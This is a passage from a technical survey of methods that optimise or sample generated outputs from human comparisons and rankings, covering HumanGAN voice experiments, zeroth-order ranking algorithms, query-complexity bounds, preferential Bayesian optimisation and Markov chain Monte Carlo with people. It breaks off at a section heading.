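Fujii and colleagues derived the experiment's two numbers from recordings of 199 women saying "a". They described the spectrum of each vowel with 513 numbers, used principal component analysis to find the combinations of those numbers that varied most across the recordings, and kept the top two. All other features of the synthetic voices, including pitch, came from the speaker closest to the average. Each synthetic vowel lasted only five milliseconds, so the program repeated it 200 times to make a sound long enough to judge.

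The researchers scaled the two numbers so that real speakers varied with a standard deviation of 1 in each. With σ also set to 1, a typical perturbation was as large as the typical difference between a real speaker and the average, and the two versions a listener heard differed by twice that much. Perturbations this large suggest that smaller ones were hard to hear.

The 2,000 comparisons were spread over 100 voices and four rounds, so each voice received only five answers per round, too few for a good estimate of its gradient. But all the voices share the same weights, so each update of the network used 500 answers, and errors in the individual estimates could partly cancel.

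The rise in naturalness, even on new random inputs, is good evidence that the estimated gradients pointed in useful directions. But Fujii and colleagues compared the generator only with its own earlier versions, so the rise doesn't show that the method makes better use of 2,000 answers than an evolutionary search would.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The choice of σ trades random error against distortion from curvature. A listener's random error does not shrink with the perturbation, but the formula multiplies it by a perturbation of size σ and then divides by σ², so the random error in the estimate is proportional to 1/σ. Halving σ therefore doubles the random error, which takes four times as many answers to undo, but reduces the distortion from curvature to a quarter. If the perturbations are too small for listeners to hear, the estimated gradient vanishes.

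The gradient can also vanish when the perturbations are large. If a sound is so far from a human voice that both versions are equally bad, the listener again has no preference, and asking more listeners does not help. An evolutionary search can leave such a region if a mutation happens to produce something better, but a gradient method with a fixed σ needs a slope nearby. Fujii and colleagues avoided this problem by using their map of perceived naturalness to choose the starting network.

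Starting too close to the best voice causes the opposite problem, mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same output whatever its input. This happens because the objective adds up the naturalness of individual voices without measuring variety, so it is highest when the network turns every random input into the single most natural voice. This conflicts with the team's stated aim of representing the whole range of voices that people accept. Four rounds were too few for the conflict to matter much, but longer training would push the generator towards that one voice. HumanDiffusion, a later method, avoids this by learning to sample from the acceptable range.

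### Asking a second question about the same sounds

HumanGAN produces one kind of output, but a speech synthesiser must produce whichever sound the text requires. *HumanACGAN* (Ueda, Fujii and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to a network that takes a label as an extra input and produces the vowel the label specifies, "i" or "e".

Naturalness alone cannot train such a network, because a perfectly natural "e" is a failure when the label is "i". For each pair of perturbed sounds, listeners therefore answered two questions: which sound was more natural, and which sounded more like the vowel on the label. The program estimated a gradient from each set of answers and combined them as

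gradient for naturalness + λ × gradient for the vowel

with λ set to 2, so that the vowel's identity counted twice as much. The listeners never had to classify a sound. They only had to say which of two sounds was the better "i" or "e", and the program could work out from this how to change the sound.

Ueda and colleagues used 50 outputs, 5 perturbations and 4 rounds, which makes 1,000 pairs and, with two questions about each, 2,000 answers. The perturbations had a σ of 2, twice as large as in the earlier experiment. They started from a network whose "i" and "e" sounds overlapped, to see whether training would separate them. Scores for naturalness and for the vowel both rose, again on new random inputs as well as old ones. The team reports that mode collapse, vanishing gradients and the difficulty of scaling to more data and dimensions remain.

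### Ranking several outputs at once

A pair of sounds gives one comparison per query. A person can view several pictures side by side, so one query with pictures can yield several comparisons. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) used this idea in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* to build an algorithm called ZO-RankSGD. It adds m different perturbations to the current output, and the rater picks the best k of the m results and ranks them.

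Such a ranking contains many comparisons. The best output beats the m − 1 others, the runner-up beats m − 2, and so on down to the k-th, which beats m − k. The total is

km − (k² + k)/2

Ranking the best three of five outputs gives 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the ten possible comparisons. The missing one is between the two unranked outputs.

For every comparison, the algorithm subtracts the loser's perturbation from the winner's, then averages the differences to get a direction. In the example with five outputs, the best perturbation has four wins and no losses, so its weight is 4/9. The next has three wins and one loss, for a weight of 2/9. The third has two of each, so its weight is zero. The two unranked perturbations have three losses each and a weight of −3/9. The algorithm moves towards perturbations with positive weights and away from those with negative weights.

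Averaging several comparisons gives a less variable direction than using one comparison, but nine comparisons from one ranking reduce the variance less than nine separate ones. Comparisons from one ranking share outputs, so an unrepresentative perturbation affects every comparison in which it appears. Tang and colleagues' variance bound has one part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another that depends on how many pairs of comparisons share an output. If people rank only the best k of m outputs, and k stays fixed while m grows, the second part levels off at a value proportional to 1/k.

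The effect can outweigh the number of comparisons. Naming the best of 100 outputs gives 99 comparisons, all involving the same winner, while fully ranking 10 outputs gives only 45. Yet in tests on mathematical functions, Tang and colleagues made faster progress with the full ranking. This is a reason to show raters fewer outputs and ask for a more complete order, although the researchers leave open which combination is best when the rater's mental effort is also considered.

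They also proved that the smallest slope the algorithm meets in T rounds falls in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of adjustable values. Reaching a slope half as steep can therefore take four times as many rounds. The proof does not require a bowl-shaped objective, which makes it more realistic for human preferences than earlier results. However, it guarantees only a nearly flat spot, which may be a local optimum or not an optimum at all. It also assumes that every ranking is correct. In simulations the algorithm tolerated some mistakes, but the team left a theory of mistaken rankings to later work.

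### A test on generated images

Tang and colleagues tested the algorithm on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using live rankings. They adjusted the starting noise from which the model produces a picture and left its weights unchanged. This requires a generation process that adds no further randomness, so that the same noise always gives the same picture and slightly different noise usually gives a similar one.

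Users of image generators often run the same prompt several times and keep the best picture. The experiment started with that picture and improved it. In each round, a person ranked several variations, and the algorithm estimated a direction from the ranking. The program then showed the current picture alongside new ones produced at several distances along that direction, and the person chose one as the starting point for the next round. This choice sets the distance without tuning and protects against a bad estimate, because the person can keep the current picture.

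In the published examples, a few rounds gave a figure more accurate fingers and eyes, and added a glass of orange juice specified in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the person with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, some of the resulting pictures were worse than the starting ones.

The researchers did the ranking themselves and showed a selection of results, so the experiment shows that the procedure can work but does not measure how often other people would prefer the final pictures. It also does not show that the algorithm came close to the true gradient. The estimated direction is always a combination of the perturbations that the person has just ranked, so a few rounds explore only a small part of the possible changes. Some of the improvement may have come from the choice at the end of each round, which is similar to selection in an evolutionary search.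 Tang and colleagues, like Fujii and colleagues, conclude that the perturbations should be as small as possible while people can still tell the results apart.

### How many comparisons a search needs

The 1/√T limit that Jamieson and colleagues proved for smooth, bowl-shaped objectives also depends on n, the number of adjustable values. Under Thurstone's noise, where a rater's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the difference in quality, no algorithm that makes T comparisons can guarantee an error that falls faster than

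√(n/T)

The proof uses at least 2^(n/8) bowls in n dimensions, which have the same shape but different lowest points and are hard to tell apart. An algorithm that guarantees a small error in every case must be able to identify the bowl. Suppose that confusing two bowls produces an error of e. In this construction, the bowls then differ by only about e at any point, so the probability of a given answer hardly depends on which bowl is the true one. A shift of e in a probability near one half gives information proportional to e². Identifying one bowl among 2^(n/8) takes information proportional to n, so T × e² must be at least of order n. The error e is therefore at least of order √(n/T).

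Jamieson and colleagues' own algorithm has a guarantee of about √(n³/T). It adjusts one number at a time, using repeated comparisons to find the best setting before moving to another. The guarantee is close to the limit for a voice with two numbers, but a hundred times worse than the limit for a voice with 100.

Noisy measurements of the gradient would be far more useful than noisy measurements of quality. With them, the error can fall as 1/T, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times as many queries instead of a hundred. Near the minimum of a bowl-shaped function, moving a small distance r from the best point lowers quality by only about r², whereas the slope there is proportional to r. Repeated noisy measurements determine either quantity to within about 1/√T. Measuring the slope therefore locates the best point to within about 1/√T, which leaves an error in quality of about 1/T, while measuring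 quality leaves r² uncertain by about 1/√T. A program that estimates the gradient from human answers is still limited to the slower rate, because it has to calculate the gradient from differences in quality.

Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the number of dimensions matters more than Jamieson and colleagues' limit implied. When an algorithm receives noisy scores, the best achievable error for these objectives is of order n/√T, where n is the number of dimensions and T is the number of queries. Doubling the dimensions therefore takes four times as many queries to reach the same error. Comparisons derived from noisy scores, as in Thurstone's law, can do no better, because an algorithm with the scores could compute the comparisons itself.

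Under this square law, using all 513 numbers of the spectrum in the vowel experiment instead of two would multiply the queries by about 66,000, from 2,000 comparisons to some 130 million. The actual increase may be smaller, because the law describes the hardest objectives of its kind and human perception may be easier. But the law explains why Fujii and colleagues, who wanted to limit the cost of the comparisons, reduced the description of a voice to two numbers before they asked anyone to listen.

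Shamir also found an exception for exactly quadratic objectives, where the error can fall as n²/T. An algorithm can then compare points far from the current one, where differences are large and easy to measure, and calculate the slope in between without distortion. Shamir explains that this does not contradict Jamieson and colleagues, whose difficult bowls are also quadratic, because their proof rules out distant queries by confining the search to a region that shrinks as T grows. Human judgements are unlikely to follow an exact quadratic, however, so large perturbations save queries but make the gradient estimate inaccurate.

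### Rankings, scores and the source of the noise

Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm…*, studies how much an algorithm loses by seeing only the order of outputs and not their scores. The paper analyses a simple method that ranks a batch of perturbed outputs, averages the perturbations in the best quarter and subtracts the average of those in the worst quarter. Ye proved that the number of queries this method needs grows in the same way as for the best known methods that use numerical scores. For bowl-shaped objectives, the error falls in proportion to d/T.

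That is faster than Jamieson and colleagues' limit, but the two results assume different kinds of noise. Ye assumes that the same random disturbance affects every output in a ranking. This fits a rater who happens to favour bright pictures today and ranks the whole batch accurately by that taste. If a rater's attention drifts from one picture to the next, each picture instead gets its own error. Jamieson and colleagues assume separate errors of this kind, and warn against comparing their results with those for shared noise. The theory therefore suggests that ranking a batch in one sitting is worthwhile if a rater's errors come mainly from mood, and less so if they come from lapses of attention.

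Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, go further and use no numerical objective. Replacing every quality score by its logarithm would leave all comparisons unchanged, so comparisons alone can reveal the gradient's direction but not its length. (HumanGAN can roughly estimate the length because its listeners also say how large a difference is.) In d dimensions, their method looks for d − 1 directions along which quality hardly changes. The only direction perpendicular to all of these must point straight uphill or downhill. Finding it to within ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to d × log(d/ε), which is close to the minimum possible.

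Each extra digit of accuracy therefore takes only a fixed number of further comparisons, but only if every answer is correct. Scheinberg and Xiong note that repeating questions can compensate for a rater's errors if the rater beats guessing by a fixed margin ν, with the number of repetitions proportional to 1/ν². For two outputs 0.1 apart in utility, where 52.5% of answers favour the better one, 1/ν² is 1,600. The margin shrinks further as the search approaches the best output. Most of the comparisons are needed because of this noise, and few because each answer gives only the order of two outputs.

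### An error that more rounds may not remove

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, analysed what happens when an algorithm simply accepts noisy answers and keeps going. In each round, it compares the current output with one perturbed version, takes a step and draws a new perturbation. They proved that the average slope over T rounds is at most of order

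1/√T + σ₁ + σ₂

where σ₁ measures the random variation in the gradient and σ₂ the random variation in the evaluations. More rounds shrink only the first term.

Their derivation also shows the trade-off that Fujii and colleagues met in practice. For a perturbation of size δ, the bound contains a term proportional to δ, from the curvature of the objective, and another proportional to σ₂/δ, from noise. Reducing δ makes the estimated slope less distorted but magnifies the noise, so no choice of δ removes both errors.

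The true error may be lower than the bound. Under Thurstone's noise, for example, Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm can make the error on a bowl-shaped objective as small as one likes, given enough queries. But some error can remain, however many queries are made, if comparisons and average scores favour different options. Suppose that a change makes a voice 1 point better for three listeners in four and 5 points worse for the fourth. The average score falls by half a point, yet three comparisons in four favour the change. Collecting more answers will make the program more likely to adopt the change, even though it lowers the average.

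Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated control system with one adjustable value and no human raters. The algorithm approached the best setting at both noise levels they tried, and slowed down as it came close.

### Language models and stored comparisons

Methods that take more work as the number of dimensions grows seem poorly suited to language models, which have billions of weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, nevertheless apply one, called ComPO, to models with 7 to 9 billion weights, among others. This was possible because ComPO takes preferences from a stored dataset and uses the model's own probabilities to settle each comparison, so no live rater has to answer its queries.

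The dataset consists of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. DPO can widen the gap between the two responses while making both less probable, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Chen and colleagues cite an example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The problem tends to arise when the two responses are similar.

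ComPO handles pairs of responses to which the model gives nearly equal probabilities. It makes a tiny random change to the weights and counts it as an improvement only if, on average across a batch of pairs, the preferred responses become more probable and the rejected ones less probable. It repeats this with many random changes, adds up those that helped, subtracts the others, and moves the weights in the resulting direction. If too few of the changes helped, it skips the update.

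To keep the number of comparisons manageable, Chen and colleagues assume that a small number of weights, s, account for most of the gradient. The number of comparisons needed for each step then grows roughly as s × log(2d/s), so doubling the total number of weights, d, adds very little. Their proof covers an idealised version of the method, but in practice they perturb only the model's last layer and set the smallest components of the estimated direction to zero.

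Even with these measures, each step used 1,600 or 1,800 random changes, and a run had 100 steps. Each run therefore needed at least 160,000 comparisons, eighty times as many as the vowel experiment. The preferences in the dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people, and versions of GPT-4 also judged the main evaluations. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.6% with DPO alone and 35.8% when ComPO followed DPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 24.1% to 26.2% on the same test, but fell from 14.4% to 10.5% on another, Arena-Hard.

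Live raters could not have made ComPO's comparisons, even for free. In one trial, a whole training run raised the probability of a preferred response by less than 2%, and each random perturbation along the way had a smaller effect still. Someone reading samples from the model before and after such a perturbation would almost never notice a difference. A computer can measure the difference exactly, so ComPO can use perturbations far too small for any human rater to detect. However, the computer measures agreement with the stored preferences, and nobody judges the new responses the model produces as it changes.

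## Using a statistical model of preference to choose the next question

The gradient methods that work with live raters use each batch of answers for one step and then discard it. Bayesian optimisation keeps every answer, fits a surrogate model of the objective to all of them, and uses that model to choose the next query. This takes more computation per query, which is worthwhile when each query takes up a person's time. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, wearable interfaces and haptic (touch-based) displays among the uses of Bayesian optimisation with people.

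### Fitting, predicting and asking

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a way of reasoning about an unknown curve, such as a photograph's utility at each brightness setting. Before anyone answers, the model allows a wide variety of smooth curves and assumes only that nearby settings tend to have similar utilities. Each answer makes the curves that fit it poorly less probable. At any one setting, the possible utilities follow a bell curve, whose centre is the model's prediction and whose width is the uncertainty.

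Suppose that a rater's scores are exact, that utilities vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that two settings have a correlation of 0.6. If the rater scores the first setting at 1, the prediction for the second rises to 0.6 and its standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. A distant setting with a correlation near zero keeps its original prediction and uncertainty.

In each round, the program fits the model to all the answers so far, calculates the prediction and uncertainty at every setting, and asks about the setting with the greatest expected benefit. It then adds the answer to the data and refits. A common measure of benefit is the expected improvement,

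EI(x) = average of max(u(x) − u(best), 0)

where u(x) is the utility of setting x, u(best) is the utility of the best setting found so far, and the average covers all the curves, weighted by their probability. A setting that turns out worse counts as zero, because the user can keep the current best.

A setting can have a high expected improvement because its predicted utility is high or because its utility is very uncertain. Asking about settings with high predictions is called exploiting, and asking about uncertain ones exploring. A search that only exploits can settle on the first decent setting it finds, while one that only explores wastes queries on settings that are almost certainly bad. Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017) note in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* that the model only has to lead the search to the best setting and does not have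 to become accurate everywhere.

### Replacing scores with comparisons

Raters use scales inconsistently, and according to Koyama and colleagues, every design near the best setting gets the top mark, so scores there don't show where to search next. Preferential Bayesian optimisation therefore asks raters to compare designs and infers the utilities from their comparisons.

Chu and Ghahramani showed in 2005 how to fit a Gaussian process to comparisons. Brochu and colleagues used this in 2007 to build a search in which the user compares the current best design with the one that has the highest expected improvement. In 2010 they applied such a search to fluid animations with up to 12 settings. González and colleagues formalised the approach in 2017, according to *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates it with a search for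 the best avocado toast, where scores are hard to give and each comparison requires eating toast. Its method reduces the work of making the options by comparing new ones with existing ones.

If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the most probable utility curve has a simple form:

u(x) = sum over comparisons of p × [k(x, winner) − k(x, loser)]

Here k is the covariance, which is large for settings close together and near zero for settings far apart. Each comparison therefore raises the curve around the winner and lowers it around the loser. The weight p is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the opposite answer, so surprising answers move the curve more. The weights and the curve depend on each other, so the program has to solve for both together.

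### Three comparisons, worked through

Suppose a program is adjusting a photograph's brightness on a scale from 0 to 100. Its model starts with a standard deviation of 2 for utility and a correlation of 0.6 between settings 30 apart, using the covariance

k(x, y) = 4 × exp(−(x − y)² / 1800)

The program first shows the photograph at 20 and 80, and the user prefers 80. The fitted curve is 0.69 at 80 and −0.69 at 20, and it peaks at about 86. But the expected improvement is greatest at 100, where the prediction is slightly lower than at 80 and much less certain.

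The program therefore compares 80 with 100, and the user again prefers 80. This lowers the curve at the bright end and moves its peak to about 72. Asking about 72 would be pure exploitation. Its expected improvement is 0.23, because 72 is so close to 80 that it can hardly be much better. The prediction at 55 is lower than at 80, but the greater uncertainty there raises the expected improvement to 0.41.

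The program asks about 55, and the user prefers it to 80. The peak moves to about 61, a setting the user has never seen. Three answers have narrowed the search to the region between 55 and 80, and the lower half looks more promising. But the model still gives 80 roughly a one-in-three chance of being truly better than 55.

### Sliders and galleries

The second query in this example went to the end of the scale. Koyama and colleagues suggest that comparison-based searches often make little progress at first because the program makes its early queries at the edges, where uncertainty is greatest. Their solution was to let people search a whole line at once. The program draws a line through the space of settings, from the current best to the point with the highest expected improvement, and maps it to a single slider. Moving the slider changes all the settings together, and a worker stops where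 the image looks best. The model treats the chosen point as preferred to both ends of the line.

They tested this on photographs with six settings: brightness, contrast, saturation and three for colour balance. In each of 15 rounds, the program posted seven slider tasks to a crowdsourcing site at $0.05 each and moved on after at least five responses. Every worker did the task twice, with the slider reversed the second time, and the program discarded responses from workers whose two answers differed by more than a quarter of the slider's length. It used the median of the remaining positions, giving it less weight if the workers disagreed widely. Each photograph cost $5.25 and took about 68 minutes on average.

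For each of six photographs, 33 other workers chose between the original, the crowd's version and automatic corrections by Photoshop and Lightroom. Depending on the photograph, 23 to 32 of them preferred the crowd's version. Koyama and colleagues conclude only that their method can find a "people's choice", not that it is better than the commercial software. In a separate crowd experiment, workers tried to match a reference photograph. After the same number of rounds, sliders had brought them closer than choosing between two or four images.

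The method assumes that workers share one preference and differ only by random error. *Introduction to Computational Design Part 2* (Koyama, 2021) distinguishes these searches, which find an average preference, from searches with a single user, which find a personal preference and can use more complex tasks. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) presents one such task for a single user. The user searches a plane instead of a line, and the program displays the plane as a grid of 25 images with the current best in the centre. The user clicks the best image, and the grid zooms in on the area around it. After four clicks, the program uses the choice to construct a new plane.

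In one published example with 12 colour settings, the user was satisfied after four planes, or 16 clicks. A preliminary study with six people suggested that novices could produce photographs they liked this way. However, the evidence that planes need fewer rounds than sliders comes from simulated users. Fewer rounds also may not save time, since the user has to inspect several grids in each one.

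### Finding an image that someone has in mind

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* applies the approach to generating a picture that a user can imagine but cannot fully describe. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built MultiBO, a system that takes over when changing the text prompt no longer helps. In each round the user sees four images and picks the one closest to the target, or several if they seem equally close or each gets something right. For a single pick, the model uses the Bradley–Terry formula extended to several options, in which an image's chance of being chosen is exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all four images, where u is an image's utility. The next four images lie near a line between the current best and the point with the highest expected improvement, with random changes to keep them from looking too much alike.

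After 50 rounds, 30 volunteers who had not steered the search compared the results of several methods and picked the two closest to each target. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%. The next best method, at 32%, was a version of MultiBO that replaced the person with an automatic measure of visual difference. The gap is striking because the automatic version could compare each image directly with the target.

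On the same measure, choosing among four images gave a better result than choosing between two, with a final difference from the target of 0.55 rather than 0.68. Six images were hardly better than four (0.54) and ten were worse (0.64), which Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute to less reliable choices. These results took 50 rounds, far more than Takagi's limit of 10 or 20, so they depend on unusually patient users. The search can also stall when all four images are equally good or equally bad.

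### Duels between a fixed set of options

Sometimes the options form a list, such as 100 possible instructions for a chatbot, rather than a continuous scale. Choosing which pairs to compare is then a dueling-bandit problem. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines must divide the plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which one did better.

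Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, used this idea to find good prompts for a language model. The program turns each candidate prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained language model that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A small neural network learns from past comparisons to predict each prompt's utility. The first prompt in each duel is the one with the highest prediction. The second is the one with the highest value of

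predicted utility + ν × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is larger for prompts unlike the first prompt and those in earlier duels, and ν sets how much the program explores. Suppose the first prompt has a predicted utility of 1.0 and ν is 1. A rival with a prediction of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1 totals 0.9, while one with 0.3 and 0.9 totals 1.2. The program chooses the second rival, which is probably worse but might be much better.

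Lin and colleagues simulated all the human judgements in their experiments. For each of 30 tasks, they measured the language model's accuracy with each prompt, used this accuracy as the prompt's utility, and drew random answers to the comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model. In a task about choosing the larger of two animals, the accuracy of the best prompt found rose from 30% at the start to 100% after 120 comparisons. On average, the method outperformed random choice and two other bandit methods, and setting ν to zero made it worse. When the simulated answers were noisy enough, all the methods performed about equally.

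### Feedback in sentences

A comparison shows which of two results someone prefers, but not why. LILO, a system by Kobalczyk and colleagues, lets people explain their preferences. In one test problem, LILO adjusts the conditions in a room, and the occupant complains of draughts at the neck and warmth from the ceiling. A language model reads such replies and uses them to judge which the person would prefer in each of 64 pairs of past results. LILO fits a Gaussian process to these judgements and uses it to choose the next conditions to try. The language model then asks new questions about the outcome.

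Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO in eight settings, with eight rounds of two questions each, and repeated each test 30 times. LILO generally found better results than a search based on comparisons, especially in the early rounds. It even did better than a search that received exact utilities for two results per round. A sentence about draughts applies to every possible room, whereas a score applies mainly to one result and similar ones. The other methods caught up as they collected more answers.

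However, all these tests used another language model in place of a person. Its instructions described the true utility function, so it could explain its preferences better than most people can. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that LILO has also worked in online experiments at Meta, but the measured advantage comes from tests with simulated people. That advantage may be smaller for qualities such as the naturalness of a voice, which listeners can hear but struggle to describe.

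### Information per second

Expected improvement ignores how long a query takes to answer, but ranking ten items takes much longer than labelling one. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses queries by the expected information divided by the expected time to answer. Its program learns to classify words as positive or negative rather than to find one best setting, but the same calculation could guide a search for one.

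To estimate the information in a query, the program draws several classifiers that fit the answers so far and predicts the reply under each. It then calculates

information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

with uncertainty measured in bits. If half the classifiers are sure that a word is positive and half are sure that it is negative, the query is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For a neutral word such as "table", every classifier may predict an even split because people themselves are inconsistent about it. The query is then worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though nobody can predict the answer.

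The researchers timed real people, 83 of them picking the most positive word from a list and 63 ranking whole lists. Picking from n words took about 4.0 + 0.63n seconds, including the time to label the chosen word. Ranking them and marking where the positive words ended took about 4.4n − 0.3 seconds. The answers used to train the classifier were simulated from existing ratings of the words. Multiplying the measured times by the number of queries gives the total time to reach 75% accuracy:

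| Query | Time per query | Queries needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark the dividing line | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking reduces the number of queries by 85% but the time by only 42%, and picking one word is slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculate that picking yields the most information per second with a list of three words, while ranking keeps improving up to ten, the longest list they considered. With different response times, the best choice became picking from two words, so a developer should time raters on the screen the raters will use. The calculation also leaves out fatigue, which could matter a great deal for someone who spends 44 seconds on each ranking of ten words.

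Even queries of the same type can require different amounts of effort. In a test of *CRED* (2026), a system that chooses pairs of robot movements for people to compare, 25 participants answered six comparisons per task. Their median mental workload rating was 1.83 with CRED, compared with 2.67 and 2.33 for two other ways of choosing the pairs.

### Why the number of settings matters

Koyama and colleagues designed the slider search for at most about a dozen settings, and tests of these methods rarely go far beyond 20. Each answer informs the model mainly about nearby combinations of values. Even if an answer covered a third of the range of each setting, covering every combination of 20 settings would take about 3.5 billion answers. Far from any answer, the model's prediction stays at its starting value, so it does not help choose the next question.

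In simulations of the gallery method, planes chosen by the model were significantly better than random planes after the first round when there were five settings. On a harder problem with 20 settings, the difference took more than ten rounds to appear. Assuming a simpler relationship helps, but not enough for a large network. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues assume that a straight boundary separates positive from negative words, and even then the minimum number of queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. At that rate, a network with a billion weights would need millions of times as many answers as a classifier with a few hundred.

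A designer can partly avoid the limit by letting another model reduce the number of settings first. The gallery method can search human body shapes because a model trained on real bodies describes them with ten numbers. Koyama and colleagues used the method to create a character from a sentence in a novel. MultiBO's image generator has about 16,000 latent dimensions, so the program adjusts a small set of shifts, rotations and bends to the generator's internal features. Lin and colleagues' program instead searches a fixed list of prompts, and uses embeddings so that an answer about one prompt informs predictions about others with similar meanings.

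These reductions work only if the smaller space still contains a good answer and places similar outputs close together. Rajagopalan and colleagues believe that MultiBO sometimes falls short of the target partly because it restricts the search to such transformations. If matching the picture in the user's mind requires a change that no shift, rotation or bend can produce, asking more questions will not help.

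## Sampling the range of outputs that people accept

Bayesian optimisation and gradient methods search for the single best output, which is all that someone adjusting a photograph needs. A generator may need a range of outputs. For example, a speech synthesiser that has learned only the most natural voice can't give two characters different voices. Sampling instead produces each output with a probability proportional to how acceptable people find it. If listeners find one voice twice as acceptable as another, a sampler produces it twice as often. An optimiser would produce only the more acceptable voice, even if the difference were slight.

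Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated how much variety language models can lose in this way. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a model of human preferences scores highly and penalises departures from the starting model. When raters choose between two responses, the ideal result of this training gives each response a probability proportional to

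starting probability × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of raters who prefer that response and β is the weight of the penalty. In practice β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the shares to the 10th to 100th power. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one response, both start out equally likely, and β is 0.1. The odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Proportional sampling would give it 80% of the time.

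### A person's choice as a step in a sampler

A program can't sample acceptable voices directly if it doesn't know which voices people accept. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique, gets around this by moving from one output to another. At each step the program has a current output x, proposes a random variation x*, and either moves to x* or stays. The aim is a rule for moving that makes the chain visit each output in proportion to some quantity f, such as its acceptability. It is enough for moves from x to x* to happen as often as moves back:

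f(x) × a(x → x*) = f(x*) × a(x* → x)

where a is the probability of accepting a proposed move, and the program is equally likely to propose either move. One rule that satisfies this condition is the Barker rule,

a(x → x*) = f(x*) / (f(x*) + f(x))

because both sides then equal f(x)f(x*) / (f(x) + f(x*)). The rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with f as an output's strength.

Sanborn and Griffiths pointed out in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* that a person can therefore replace the rule. The program shows the person the current output and the proposed one, asks which fits a category such as "giraffe", and makes the chosen output the new current one. If the choices follow the formula, the chain eventually visits outputs in proportion to their strength, without anyone having to assign a number to that strength.

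Suppose A is three times as strong as B and the program always proposes switching to the other. The person moves from B to A three times in four, and from A to B one time in four. If the chain spends 75% of its time at A, it leaves A in 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 19% of steps and returns in 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19%, so the proportions stay at 3 to 1.

This works only because people are inconsistent. If a rater always picked the better output, the chain would never move from a better output to a worse one, so it would climb to a peak and stay there. The basic method assumes that people choose each option in proportion to its strength, which psychologists call probability matching. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, note that people often do this, but that motivated participants can be more consistent. To account for this, the paper raises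 each strength to a power γ, so that the chain samples in proportion to f^γ. If γ is 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The peaks stay in the same places, but the samples cluster more closely around them.

In the noisy-rater model of Harrison and colleagues, γ rises as the noise falls. The spread of the samples therefore depends on the raters' inconsistency as well as on the range they accept, so careless raters would make that range look wider than it is.

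Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories whose true spread they knew. They taught participants that the heights of fish from a farm followed a bell curve, while ocean fish could be any height within a range. The participants then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. The analysis covered 40 people and left out eight whose chains had started from different heights and never crossed. The average height of the sampled fish closely matched the average in training. The samples varied more for people who had learned a wider curve, but they tended to vary too much. Perceptual noise or a γ below 1 could explain this excess.

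### One slider at a time

The program also has to set how far each proposal differs from the current output. Small variations make exploration slow, while large ones make it hard to locate a peak precisely. Gibbs Sampling with People, the method of Harrison and colleagues, avoids this choice by using sliders. A person moves a slider that controls one of the output's numbers, such as the lightness of a colour, and stops where the result fits best. The next person starts from that result and adjusts another number, and the chain cycles through the numbers repeatedly.

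An ordinary Gibbs sampler draws a new value for one number at random, from its distribution given the current values of the others. If a person perceives the utility at every slider position plus independent extreme-value noise, and stops at the highest total, the probability of stopping at position i is

exp(γuᵢ) / sum of exp(γuⱼ) over all positions j

where uᵢ is the utility at position i. This is the distribution that a Gibbs sampler needs to produce whole outputs in proportion to exp(γu).

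Real raters do not quite fit the assumptions. They rarely try every position, and someone who misjudges one position will probably misjudge its neighbours too. Harrison and colleagues leave the related errors to future work. They expect the untried positions to do little harm, because people concentrate on the most promising part of the slider.

A chain can pass between people to sample their shared preferences, or stay with one person to sample that person's own preferences. In an experiment on emotional speech, the two designs gave similar results.

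### How averaging turns sampling into optimisation

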